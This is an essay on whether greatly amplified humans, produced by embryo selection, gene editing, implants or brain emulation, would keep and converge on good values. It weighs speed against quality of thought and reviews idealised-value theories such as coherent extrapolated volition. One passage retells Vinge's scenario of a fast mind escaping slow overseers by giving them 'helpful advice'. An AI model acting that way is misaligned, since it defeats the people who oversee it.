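# Would greatly amplified humans converge on good values? Intelligence, speed of thought and psychological stability

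## What it means to amplify a human mind, and what is in question

Human intelligence amplification is any method that makes a living person, or future people, much better at solving problems limited by thinking. Candidate methods include choosing among embryos by their genes, editing those genes, wiring electronics into the brain and running a copy of a brain on a computer. None of these methods has yet made anyone much more intelligent. Whether they would work is a scientific question, separate from the question of what a greatly amplified person would want. Someone who cared about other people before amplification might not still care afterwards, and several such people might not come to want the same things.

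The question is prominent now because of a dispute about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that machines much smarter than people would probably kill everyone, said in a 2023 podcast interview that raising human intelligence "has a chance of going right", whereas he saw no realistic hope, for now, of building a vastly intelligent machine safely. He called human enhancement one of several Hail Mary passes. This comparison leaves open how good the chance is.

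Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares discussed the idea at greater length in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want amplified researchers to solve the alignment problem of how to build an AI whose goals are reliably good for people. They compare present researchers to alchemists, who could not tell whether they understood something or only felt that they did. They think people somewhat more capable than Einstein might learn to notice their own rationalising, until they expected an idea to work only when it would. They prefer to start with humans, whom they call "pre-aligned" because the cleverest people care about others much as everybody else does. Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan very uncertain, and they want AI development to stop first, since the amplified researchers might need decades.

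### What counts as intelligence

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has spelled out the notion in more detail than they have. He is not a neutral party, since he co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes genetic engineering of humans, as Undark reported in *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), he defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems where the bottleneck is thinking rather than muscle or money. This broad definition includes mathematics and engineering, as well as wisdom, good judgement, philosophical ability, empathy and performance under stress. It excludes kindness, agreeableness, emotional regulation, determination and conscientiousness.

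In practice, however, he writes that intelligence means IQ, because IQ is fairly easy to measure and a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase. So although his definition of intelligence includes wisdom and empathy, the available methods would not target them. He concedes that raising only the measurable traits could distort people somehow.

On Benson-Tilsen's definition, a person could gain 50 IQ points and stay exactly as kind or as cruel as before, so any link between intelligence and goodness has to come from evidence or argument. He includes the worry that intelligence could increase without goodness in a list of reasons to think amplification harmful, which he compiled as an exercise in doubt and much of which he does not believe. A three-year-old who suddenly acquired an adult's strength would do little harm if adult self-control came with it, but the strength alone would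 be a disaster. How well this analogy fits depends on how far wisdom rises with IQ.

### The routes and how far they have come

Embryo selection is already on sale. A fertility clinic produces several embryos, a company scores each one by adding up thousands of small genetic effects, and the parents choose which to implant. In September 2026 the New York start-up Nucleus Genomics announced a model with an expected gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is about half that, some 7 points, because parents choosing without the test would on average get an average embryo. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated the gain from ten embryos at about 3 points.

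The 7-point figure is the company's own projection, and no child has grown up to confirm it. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* raises a standard objection to such scores, that part of what looks genetic in them arises because genetically similar people tend to share regions and social circumstances. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings, which partly answers the objection because siblings mostly share a household. All of them were of European ancestry, though, and the advertising industry's watchdog found that the company had not shown it could pick out the highest-IQ embryo in a batch. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says nobody should use this kind of screening in clinics yet.

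Editing could in principle go much further, because it would build a genome instead of choosing from a handful. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) contains a rough calculation. Existing scores explain more than 12 percent of the variation in IQ, which makes the correlation between score and IQ about 0.35; he rounds it down to one third. Suppose that engineers could produce a cell whose score lies ten standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation is the usual unit of spread, 15 points on the IQ scale.) The expected gain in IQ is then

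10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points.

The sum assumes that genetic effects keep adding up far outside the observed range. Producing such a person also requires a cell that can develop into a healthy child, and nobody knows how to give an engineered cell the right epigenetic state, the chemical settings that control which genes are active. Benson-Tilsen regards this as the main bottleneck. Editing adults' brain cells would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but he considers two or three standard deviations an optimistic upper limit for this method, because many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood and many cells would never receive the edits.

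Embryo editing today is very far from amplifying a human mind. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how scientists at Origin Genomics in New York take stem cells from donated embryos and test whether they can correct mutations that cause inherited disease. Using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States. The company's chief executive denies any interest in enhancement, though some academic researchers doubt that firms in the field are frank about their aims.

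Current brain implants restore lost abilities. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 trial participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September, Reuters reported. The participants have paralysis and control a computer by thought. Several have matched the 8 to 10 bits per second that an able-bodied person manages with a mouse, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), and no health authority has approved the device. Musk speaks of one day "augmenting intelligence", as IBTimes UK reported in *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*, but getting information out of the brain faster does not improve the thinking itself. Benson-Tilsen considers the obstacle partly conceptual, because programmers have no idea what computation an implant should perform to help someone think. He has more hope for connecting regions of the brain to one another, but he estimates this would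 take over a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and current electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

The most radical route is emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain detailed enough to think as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires an emulation to reproduce the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, which is a stricter condition than similar behaviour. A language model trained on a man's diary could imitate his style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not.

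Biologists have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit fly brains but, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, they have never recorded the individual signals of more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) reports that the most advanced model of a whole organism simulates a tiny worm that moves but cannot learn. The same memo quotes Maximilian Schons's estimate that the first human emulation might come by the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years. It suggests that even this emulation would probably be a generic brain with fixed connections and no particular person's character.

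This last point matters more than the dates for a question about values. A brain changes its connections as it learns, and nobody yet knows the rules that govern those changes. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might be coherent and recognisable but differ from the original in emotions and personality, much as long-term use of a drug can change a person. Benson-Tilsen therefore rates the danger of value drift, a change in values that the earlier person would not endorse, as much higher for emulation than for the other routes.

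### Two sizes of gain

Benson-Tilsen uses "strong amplification" to mean a gain of about 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person a genius or a genius one of the world's top minds. By Nucleus's own figure, embryo selection adds less than a quarter of 30 points. Benson-Tilsen eventually wants there to be many people seven standard deviations above the mean. Ordinary variation would produce such a person about once in a trillion births, so probably none is alive. By the arithmetic given earlier, reaching that level from average parents would take a score that explained about half of the variation in IQ, rather than an eighth. He stops at seven because he thinks going further would add unnecessary risk.

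A mind vastly beyond any human is a different case. An emulation does not have to fit inside a skull. It could run faster, which is different from having better thoughts, and it could rewrite itself repeatedly. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded human as both very powerful and disconnected from humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for much less. They have in mind people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or John von Neumann, with ordinary human brains and emotions. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement explicitly contrasts them with people who must keep their minds intact while "turning into vast superintelligences".

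Arguments about small amplifications often do not apply to large ones, and vice versa. Evidence on how very able people behave is relevant to a gain of 30 IQ points, because many people are already that far above the average. It provides little information about a gain of seven standard deviations, and almost none about an emulation on its thousandth revision of itself. The fear that a mind might break down while growing a millionfold does not apply to a child who is born with unusually favourable genes and grows up over twenty years.

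However, modest amplification may lead to great amplification. A scientist with 50 extra IQ points would presumably be better at inventing the next method of amplification, and she might want it. Anyone who defends the modest proposal because it is modest needs some reason to expect it to stay that way.

### Four claims that can come apart

The claim that amplified humans would converge on good values combines several ideas, and it helps to separate them by distinguishing a person's motives from their reflective goals. Motives are what move someone to act, such as affection, ambition, pity or spite. Reflective goals are what a person would want after thinking the matter through. A man may feel a strong urge to humiliate a rival, yet not want to once he has thought it over. Amplification makes this distinction more important because a far more capable person can think further and do more to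 act on their conclusions.

The table sets out the claims, each with a case in which it is false and the other three are true.

| Claim | A case in which only this claim fails |
|---|---|
| People's starting motives are good. | Envious people stay envious, but on reflection they all disown their envy and want everyone to flourish. |
| Those motives survive amplification (value preservation). | People who helped strangers out of obedience to God lose their faith, and all end up wanting to help strangers for the strangers' own sake. |
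| Different people arrive at the same reflective goals (convergence). | One kind person comes to want above all the relief of suffering, another the protection of freedom, and both goals are good. |
| The goals they arrive at are good. | Everyone keeps a sincere compassion, and everyone concludes that the kindest course is to end all life painlessly. |

Some of these cases rest on assumptions that a reader may reject. The cases of the envious and the compassionate people both assume that motives don't fully determine reflective goals. If they did, bad motives that survived would lead to bad goals and good motives to good ones, so neither the claim about starting motives nor the claim about final goals could fail without the other. The case of suffering and freedom assumes that more than one set of goals can be good. If only one set is good, people who all reach good goals have reached the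 same ones, so convergence cannot fail by itself.

What counts as preserving values also depends on how a person is amplified. For an adult with an implant, it means keeping the motives they had before. A child from an edited embryo has no earlier motives, so the comparison must be with the motives the child would have developed without the edit.

How important each claim is depends on who gets amplified. Yudkowsky and Soares picture a team whose members are visibly altruistic from the outset, so the motives of humanity at large matter less than the skill of whoever chooses them. Benson-Tilsen assumes open access, because he thinks restricting it is largely infeasible and ethically fraught. The motives that matter are then those of anyone who wants the treatment, and he lists the possibility that early users would be unusually reckless or overconfident. Convergence also matters more under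 open access, since many powerful people with different goals may fight even if all those goals are decent.

Even together, the four claims do not guarantee good conduct. The envious people in the table have excellent reflective goals, but any of them might still ruin a colleague in a moment of envy.

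## Thinking faster and thinking better

Amplification could give a person a speed gain, letting her have the same thoughts in less time. It could also give her a quality gain, letting her have thoughts that she could not have had before, however long she took. An adult who follows a proof in a minute instead of an hour has had a speed gain. An extra month to study the proof won't help a four-year-old follow it, because she needs to grow up first, and growing up will change what she wants as well as what she understands.

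Methods of amplification differ in how much they would improve the speed and the quality of thought. Edited genes and brain implants leave neurons firing at roughly their usual pace, so any large improvement would have to be mostly in quality. An emulation can run faster on faster hardware, even if nobody understands how it thinks. A comment on the forum post *We have to Upgrade* similarly says that emulations might gradually grow into enormous minds of human origin, but that extra hardware would at least let people speed them up and copy them. If emulation ever works, its first large gain will probably be in speed.

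### Bostrom's three forms and Vinge's dog

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds human ability. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for a reading group, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is best at work that divides into parts, and it improves when more intellects join or when they organise themselves better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* adds that it must also be at least as fast as a typical human mind. Bostrom explains quality by comparing humans with other animals, since a chimpanzee's difficulty with algebra does not come from a lack of time.

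The collective form adds less than it seems to. According to the summary, one sufficiently fast mind could do all the parts of a divided task in turn, without members having to communicate. But a group has an advantage when its members know different things and approach problems differently, as they often do. This matters for values because people with different outlooks can catch each other's moral mistakes.

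Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had made a similar distinction two decades earlier in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a merely fast mind "weakly superhuman" and thought that strong superhumanity would be profoundly different. He asked readers to imagine speeding up a dog's mind enormously, and wondered whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would give the dog any human insight. He evidently thought it would not, though he added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

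If he is right, some minds will never reach certain insights just by having more time. The example doesn't show that humans have any such limit. Perhaps a human mind, unlike a dog's, could reach any insight given enough time.

### What a thousandfold speed gain amounts to

A mind that runs *s* times as fast as a brain experiences *s* × *T* of subjective time in a period *T* of ordinary time.

| Ordinary time | Subjective time at 1,000 times normal speed | Subjective time at 1,000,000 times |
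|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 month | 83 years | 83,000 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

An hour's talk with an ordinary person would therefore last a thousandfold emulation about six weeks.

Bostrom's illustrations, which Milan quotes at length in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), mostly agree with this arithmetic. Bostrom writes that at 10,000 times normal speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed would feel like four and a half years, which is about right for a thesis. He also imagines such a mind watching a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours, which is an exaggeration. A cup dropped from a height of one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter.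 That would still give the emulation time to order a new cup and read a scientific paper before the dropped one landed.

Nobody knows how fast an emulation could run. *Superintelligence 5* puts electronic components at ten million times the speed of neurons, but simulating whether one neuron fires takes many component operations in sequence. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors this requires, but they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain were well over a thousand transistor switches long. Ten million divided by a thousand is ten thousand, so Bostrom's lower figure exceeds no obvious limit. That calculation assumes ideal, purpose-built circuitry. An early emulation on general-purpose computers might run more slowly than the person it copied.

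The economist Robin Hanson describes a society of emulations, or "ems", in his book *The Age of Em*. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that the typical em would run about 1,000 times faster than a human. An em could also change its speed, running faster if someone paid for more processors.

### Why speed might be the safer gain

The first argument for preferring speed is that a pure speed gain changes only the rate of thought. The fast person takes the same mental steps in the same order, so her affections and scruples work as before, and in the same circumstances she wants what she would have wanted at ordinary speed. She also has longer to think before each decision. At a thousand times normal speed, a minister with one hour to answer an ultimatum would have six weeks to think, and could sleep on the decision, look for errors and write out the opposite case. Yudkowsky assumed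 something like this benefit when he proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on what people would want if, among other things, they "thought faster".

A quality gain offers no comparable assurance, because it changes the person who does the judging. Suppose a woman believes that a promise to a dying friend binds her even if nobody else will ever know of it. After a quality gain, she grasps a consideration that used to be beyond her and concludes that such promises don't bind anyone. Her earlier self could not have followed the reasoning, so she could not have told whether this was an insight or a corruption. With a speed gain, her earlier self could in principle read the notes and check any step. Checking every step of a subjective century of thought would take her a century, but she could still check a sample.

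Vinge worried that a mind that grew great enough might look back and feel little sympathy for the soul it was originally. He gives no argument that it would lose that sympathy, and adults usually remain fond of children whose concerns they have outgrown. But adults were once children themselves, and they live among other adults who expect them to be kind to children. A mind that had outgrown everybody would remember being like them, but it would have no peers who expected it to be kind.

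The argument for speed supports the claim that a person's values would be preserved, but it gives very little reason to think those values are good. An envious man who thinks a thousand times faster is still envious, and he can do about six weeks of planning in an hour. If he has always mistaken his resentment for a sense of justice, he will build a more elaborate theory of justice on it. Better thinking might be the only thing that would let him see his mistake, though it could also overturn a decent person's scruples. So whether someone should prefer faster thinking to better thinking depends partly on how good she thinks the starting values are.

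### What changes over a long subjective life

The argument's weak point is the phrase "in the same circumstances". A fast person's circumstances differ from an ordinary person's because everything around her seems slower to her and she may experience a far longer life.

How much time her values have to change depends on how long she runs at high speed. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would do thirty years of research in eleven days. If she then slowed to ordinary speed, she would have had no more time to change than any scientist late in a career. If she ran for a whole calendar year, she would have had a thousand years. No one has lived long enough to show how far one person's values move in that time. The history of societies is a poor guide, since they change partly because people die and others with different views replace them. A plan that limits subjective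 time therefore carries less risk of her values changing than one that sets a calendar deadline and lets her run until then.

Other people also become less able to correct her. Suppose she mentions a bad idea to an ordinary friend on Monday, and the friend objects on Tuesday. For her, 2.7 years have passed, in which she could build on the idea and perhaps organise her life around it. A friend's raised eyebrow can normally stop a foolish line of thought within seconds, but she would wait what feels like almost three hours for even a ten-second reaction.

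Vinge considered this imbalance as a problem for people trying to control a fast mind. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge thought the prisoner could, over some years, devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Each of those years would be 32 seconds to the masters. Vinge's prisoner wants to escape, whereas the fast researcher may want her friends to correct her, but the masters and the friends both have almost no time to understand what the fast mind has been doing.

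She could reduce the isolation by slowing down. Hanson's ems can change speed, so she could have an hour-long conversation at ordinary human speed and experience it as an hour. But anyone still running at full speed would gain six weeks on her during that hour. A researcher with no rivals could easily accept that, but one in a race probably couldn't, or would tell herself that she couldn't.

She could also talk to other fast minds. If they are copies of her, they share her blind spots, at least at first, so their agreement is weak evidence that she is right. A group of emulations of different people would be much better at catching errors, because it would have the variety that makes real groups useful. But the group would still be cut off from everyone else, and its members might drift together without noticing. Bostrom notes, in a passage included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick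 Bostrom’s*, that his definition of collective superintelligence does not imply that a more intelligent society is wiser. He describes wisdom as "the ability to get the important things approximately right". A fast and clever community could get important things wrong for centuries of its own time before outsiders could check its work.

Thinking faster also doesn't make evidence from the outside world arrive sooner. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* observed that even a superintelligent drug developer might have to wait years to see what a drug does to patients. Some moral questions require similar waits. To find out whether a new way of raising children makes them happy as adults, people have to wait for the children to grow up. For a person thinking at a thousand times normal speed, that would take about twenty thousand subjective years, during which they may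 become very attached to a guess.

### Ageing at high speed

These worries assume that the fast mind stays flexible enough to change. Hanson doubts that it would for long. In the same interview he said that his typical em would experience roughly a subjective century (83 years, to be exact) in each calendar month, after which it would need to retire. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on the book, he expects an economy of this kind to double every month for a year or two, until something else happens. To a typical em that period would last between one and two thousand years, or at least ten consecutive working lives. The person making decisions at the end would therefore not be the one who made them at the start, unless somebody had restarted an earlier copy.

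Lemire (2015) attributes to Hanson a view of software that would explain the need to retire. Programmers often say that a program decays when nobody maintains it, because the systems around it change. Hanson holds that a program also becomes less flexible the more people update it, until the only option is to throw it away. Lemire states the idea as a conjecture that any software system, including an advanced intelligence, becomes less flexible and more fragile over time. A fast emulation would have little trouble keeping up with its surroundings, because hardly anything in the slow world would change during its subjective century. But on Hanson's view it would still become less flexible, because it would have spent that century learning, and everything it learned would count as an update.

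The conjecture is plausible but rests on an analogy between software and brains. Programmers modify software deliberately and often clumsily, while a brain has evolved to modify itself. Old people tend to be less flexible than young ones, but it is hard to tell how much of this comes from physical decay, such as dying neurons and hardening blood vessels, and how much from decades of settled habit. An emulation need not reproduce the decay, but it would still have the inflexibility that comes from habit.

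If Hanson is right, both sides of the argument about speed are weaker. A mind that becomes rigid after a century will not drift indefinitely, so a thousand subjective years may change it less than we might expect. But the extra time for checking is also less valuable, because in the later decades the mind no longer revises its conclusions easily. Fragility is a separate danger from rigidity, because a fragile mind might keep its values for a long time and then fail abruptly.

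Vinge's guesses about endurance are much larger than Hanson's and not very consistent with each other. He wrote that a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time. The mind in his example runs a million times faster than its captors, so three weeks would be about 57,000 subjective years. Later in the same paper, he suggests that a mind of fixed capacity would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, which the mind in his example would reach in a day or two. The guesses range from one century to hundreds of centuries because so little is known about how long such minds would last.

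Vinge concluded from the tape loop that a mind must grow to live indefinitely. This is a problem for anyone who advocates increasing only a mind's speed. Over a short enough period, the mind can run faster without growing, which keeps the assurance that comes from leaving it unchanged. Over a very long period, it goes stale unless it grows, and that growth is a gain in quality.

### Whether enough speed amounts to quality

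Gains in speed and gains in quality may not differ in kind. A person with a pencil, enough paper and unlimited patience can carry out any computation one step at a time. If a better mind's thinking is a computation, an ordinary person could work through it by hand and arrive at the same answers. A dog could not, because it cannot follow written instructions. On this view, humans have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and a quality gain for a human is just a very large speed gain.

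The argument is sound in principle, but it is useless in practice if the person works entirely by hand. Suppose that one second of the better mind's thought takes 10^15 elementary steps, and that a person completes one step per second on paper. Even at a million times normal speed, reproducing that single second would take

10^15 ÷ 10^6 = 10^9 seconds, or about 32 calendar years.

A fast person would look for shortcuts, and working memory, the handful of ideas that someone can hold in mind at once, shows how these might work. Bostrom puts human capacity at four or five items. A participant in the reading group's discussion suggested that the limit might exist because the brain has to try the items in every possible order, and the number of orders grows very quickly. Five items have 5! = 120 orders and nine items have 9! = 362,880, about 3,000 times as many. On that assumption, a designer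 with 3,000 times more computing power could either run the old mind 3,000 times faster or let it hold nine ideas at the old speed. If the brain only compares items in pairs, going from five to nine takes little more than three times the computing power. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Under both, the same hardware could provide either more speed or a larger working memory, but someone would have to redesign the mind to enlarge its working memory. Without the redesign, the fast person still holds five ideas at once and writes down the rest.

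Notes, copies and computers would help her a great deal. A mathematician who cannot hold a long proof in her head can still write it, and a team can write one that no member fully grasps. But the history of science gives some reason to doubt how far extra effort can go. Another participant reported counting significant advances on four different lists and finding that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists rose. If so, the rate of recognised breakthroughs stayed about the same despite vastly more thinking. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The count was unpublished, and it partly measures how many breakthroughs people have the attention to recognise. A single fast thinker would keep track of her own results better than scientists keep track of each other's,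 but she would still find the remaining problems harder.

Bostrom accepts that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. He says they have the same indirect reach but differ in direct reach, the tasks they can do immediately. A fast emulation could spend subjective centuries studying her own brain and then improve it. So speed may lead to higher-quality thinking even if speed alone never amounts to it, and a speed gain stays safe only as long as the fast person chooses not to use it to improve her brain.

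Whether an answer comes from insight or from centuries of step-by-step work may not matter much for problem-solving, but it matters more for values. In John Searle's thought experiment, a man follows rules for arranging Chinese characters and produces sensible replies without understanding a word. A person who only thinks faster could likewise work out that she ought to care about some kind of creature she has always ignored, without seeing why. She might trust the conclusion and act on it, as people follow a doctor's advice, but it would not move her as seeing an animal in pain does. A person who thinks better, not just faster, might see why the creature matters.

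The difference between thinking faster and thinking better shrinks over time, because people learn. After years of practice, a chess master sees at a glance a threat that she would have needed an hour to find as a beginner. A fast person who worked through her notes for decades might likewise come to see immediately what she once had to calculate. Her thinking would then have improved in quality without anyone editing her brain. The claim that a speed gain leaves a person with the same mind is therefore a good description of an emulation that runs fast for an afternoon to check a decision, but not of one that has been running for three hundred subjective years.

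## What it would be to converge on good values

Someone who thinks for three hundred subjective years, or becomes able to have thoughts that used to be beyond her, may end up wanting different things. Judging whether that change is an improvement requires some standard for good values.

One option is to adopt a moral theory that philosophers have already written down. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test this by imagining an all-powerful genie that will literally and permanently enforce any consistent theory it is given. If asked to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one blissful experience. If asked to minimise suffering, it kills everyone painlessly. If asked to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm infer that no existing theory captures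 everything people care about. They recommend starting instead from idealised values, the values people would hold under improved conditions. This avoids having to write out the answer beforehand, but it still requires saying which conditions count as improved and what follows if improved people disagree.

### Observers, advisers and reasoners

Roderick Firth gave the idea a classic form in 1952. On his definition, an act is right if every ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once. He is consistent, has no stake in the outcome and feels no special attachment to anyone, but is otherwise a normal human being. Firth did not require him to be kind or just, since a definition of rightness that relied on such words would be circular. So if one ideal observer would approve of a lie and another would condemn it, the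 lie is neither right nor wrong.

In the 1980s, Peter Railton defined what is good for a person as what a fully informed version of that person would want for their actual self. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. The informed self is an adviser rather than a model to imitate. For example, a woman who knew everything would not need a dictionary, but she could still advise her ordinary self to buy one. Railton does not require different people's advisers to agree.

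David Lewis argued in 1989 that to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't crave them does not value smoking. On Lewis's account, something is a genuine value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. He left open how many people "we" includes, and he did not claim that all of humanity would agree.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that when people ask what there is reason to do, they assume an answer that does not depend on who is asking. On his view, such reasons exist only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. For Smith, a fully rational person has every relevant true belief and no false ones, and has made her desires as coherent as she can. His evidence for convergence is that moral argument has sometimes led people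 to agree, as it did over slavery. Where disagreement persists, he suspects that one side has often deferred to an authority instead of thinking freely.

Coherence seems too weak to produce the convergence Smith needs. A man who cares only about his family and a woman who cares equally about everyone can each remove every contradiction from their desires without their values becoming any more alike. Smith needs reasoning to give people new basic desires, and whether it can is a question for the next section.

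If amplified people disagreed even under ideal conditions, Smith would have to conclude that nobody has moral reasons. Firth would have to conclude only that the disputed questions have no answers, and Railton could accept that different things are good for different people. None of them thinks that agreement alone makes goals good. A drug that made everyone worship the same pop star would produce complete agreement, but under the wrong conditions.

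### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to all of humanity. He proposed that the first instruction for an extremely powerful AI should be to predict what improved people would want and act where their wishes agreed.

| Clause | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | Corrects factual mistakes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. |
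| "thought faster" | Allows more thinking and also, by Yudkowsky's explicit choice, better thinking. |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Discounts motives that people disown. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. |
| "had grown up farther together" | Lets the predicted people influence each other, so that nobody reflects alone in a padded cell. |
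| "converges rather than diverges" | Leaves options open where humanity's future choices are unpredictable. |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | Looks for strong agreement between people, which is not the same as a majority vote. |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Ignores desires that people would not want anyone to take into account. |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself. |

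Yudkowsky has three terms for what makes such predictions hard to act on. Spread is unpredictability, as when a person might come to want either of two things depending on unforeseeable events. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a man would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a short-distance wish. A medium-distance wish would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious to her, and a long-distance wish would baffle her.

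These terms help specify how much agreement is enough. A weak, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. Yudkowsky also gives predicted people more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's very distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now grasp. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill everybody's life with them. In a passage added to the same paper, he moved these rules out of the starting procedure because they might make it too hard for people to agree on better ones.

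The proposal does not guarantee a good result. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if only 20 percent of people were nice, or would become nice on reflection. The other 80 percent might permit anyone with a computer to create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule would not harm the 80 percent themselves. He replies that anyone who condemns humanity must have some better standard, and that this standard also comes from a human brain, where the procedure can find it. But that shows only that the critic has the standard, and the critic may belong to the 20 percent. Yudkowsky accepts that the bad outcome is possible. His main safeguard is a trusted person who would look at the predicted result and could switch the system off, but could not edit the result.

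He also does not mind if different starting definitions lead the procedure to different self-consistent results, as long as each would be a nice place to live. *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later post, describes the aim as laying all of humanity's possible reflective equilibria over one another and finding what has the most coherent support among them. A reflective equilibrium is a state in which someone's principles and her judgements about particular cases fit together.

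Human intelligence amplification would achieve only part of this. It could help people know more and think better, but it would not by itself make them more like the people they wish they were. A few people amplified before everyone else would also grow up further without the rest of humanity. And an AI could in principle predict several possible futures for a person and compare them, whereas an amplified person lives through only one and is changed by it.

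### Whether the improved self is a good judge

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no single person could be fully informed about all the lives open to her. She would have to know what each life is like for the person living it, which takes a certain character as well as the facts. A contemplative nun finds something in silence that an ambitious politician cannot, and she would be unmoved by a close election that excites the politician. A woman who felt both attractions just as strongly would not experience either life as the nun or the politician does.

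David Sobel had raised a similar problem a year earlier and considered solving it by having the woman live each life in turn, forget it before she began the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But a devout life feels different in the memory of someone who also remembers losing her faith, and some lives depend on ignorance of the alternatives. A defender can answer that people choose sensibly between careers after sampling very little of each. Such limited experience is enough for practical advice but not for Lewis's or Firth's theories, because on those theories the fully informed reaction is what makes something valuable or right, so it has to be possible at least in principle.

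An improvement in the quality of intelligence might let one mind hold many more perspectives than any human can. But the more perspectives it could hold, the less it would resemble the woman whose good it was supposed to judge.

Sobel also doubted that the improved self would judge the ordinary one's life fairly. Many people think they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. A vastly better-informed self might see an ordinary life similarly and advise against continuing it, even though the person living it is content. Railton's theory partly avoids this objection because his adviser must say what she would want for herself in the ordinary person's position. But people who imagine having brain damage also try to put themselves in that position, and they may still misjudge it. A defender could stipulate that the adviser cares about the ordinary person, but would then have to explain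 what it is to care well for someone. That seems to require knowing what is good for her, which is what the theory was meant to explain. Amplified humans would face this problem if they made decisions for billions of people whose lives looked meagre to them.

In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone should appeal to idealised selves. People who want to know the time ask someone with a good watch, because she is likely to be right about a fact that does not depend on her. If moral facts are independent in the same way, it makes sense to consult informed and clear-headed judges. But many who appeal to idealised selves deny that there are independent moral facts. They hold that something is good because the idealised person wants it, so her wants cannot be more accurate than anyone else's. Enoch suspects that they idealise mainly to avoid embarrassing results, such as having to call a sadist's pleasures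 good.

Sobel replied in 2009 that information makes a desire fit its object. A man who reaches for a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin does not want what is in the glass. This explains why the improved person needs facts, but not why she should also be calm, sympathetic or free of hatred, since a cruel man may fully understand what he wants to do. Dale Dorsey thinks both sides overlooked how many roles idealisation can play. In his view, subjectivism, the theory that a person's good depends on her own attitudes, requires some idealisation, but not the kind most subjectivists have in mind.

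This dispute affects how much amplification could achieve. If moral facts are independent of everyone's attitudes, more intelligent people might discover them as they discover facts in physics. If not, greater intelligence can still help people correct mistakes about what they are choosing and find conflicts among their wishes, but after that there is nothing more to discover about what to want.

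### Many improved selves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had been inclined to accept this kind of subjectivism, argued in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values that there are many ways to improve a person and no neutral way to choose among them. Even the seemingly modest requirement of full information could be met only by a mind vastly bigger than a human one. He imagines such a version of himself recommending a world of intricate machinery, whose appeal it cannot explain to him, over a world of happy puppies. He would agree if he went through the process that produced this mind, but he would also agree with someone who had successfully brainwashed him, so his agreement would not show that the process was good.

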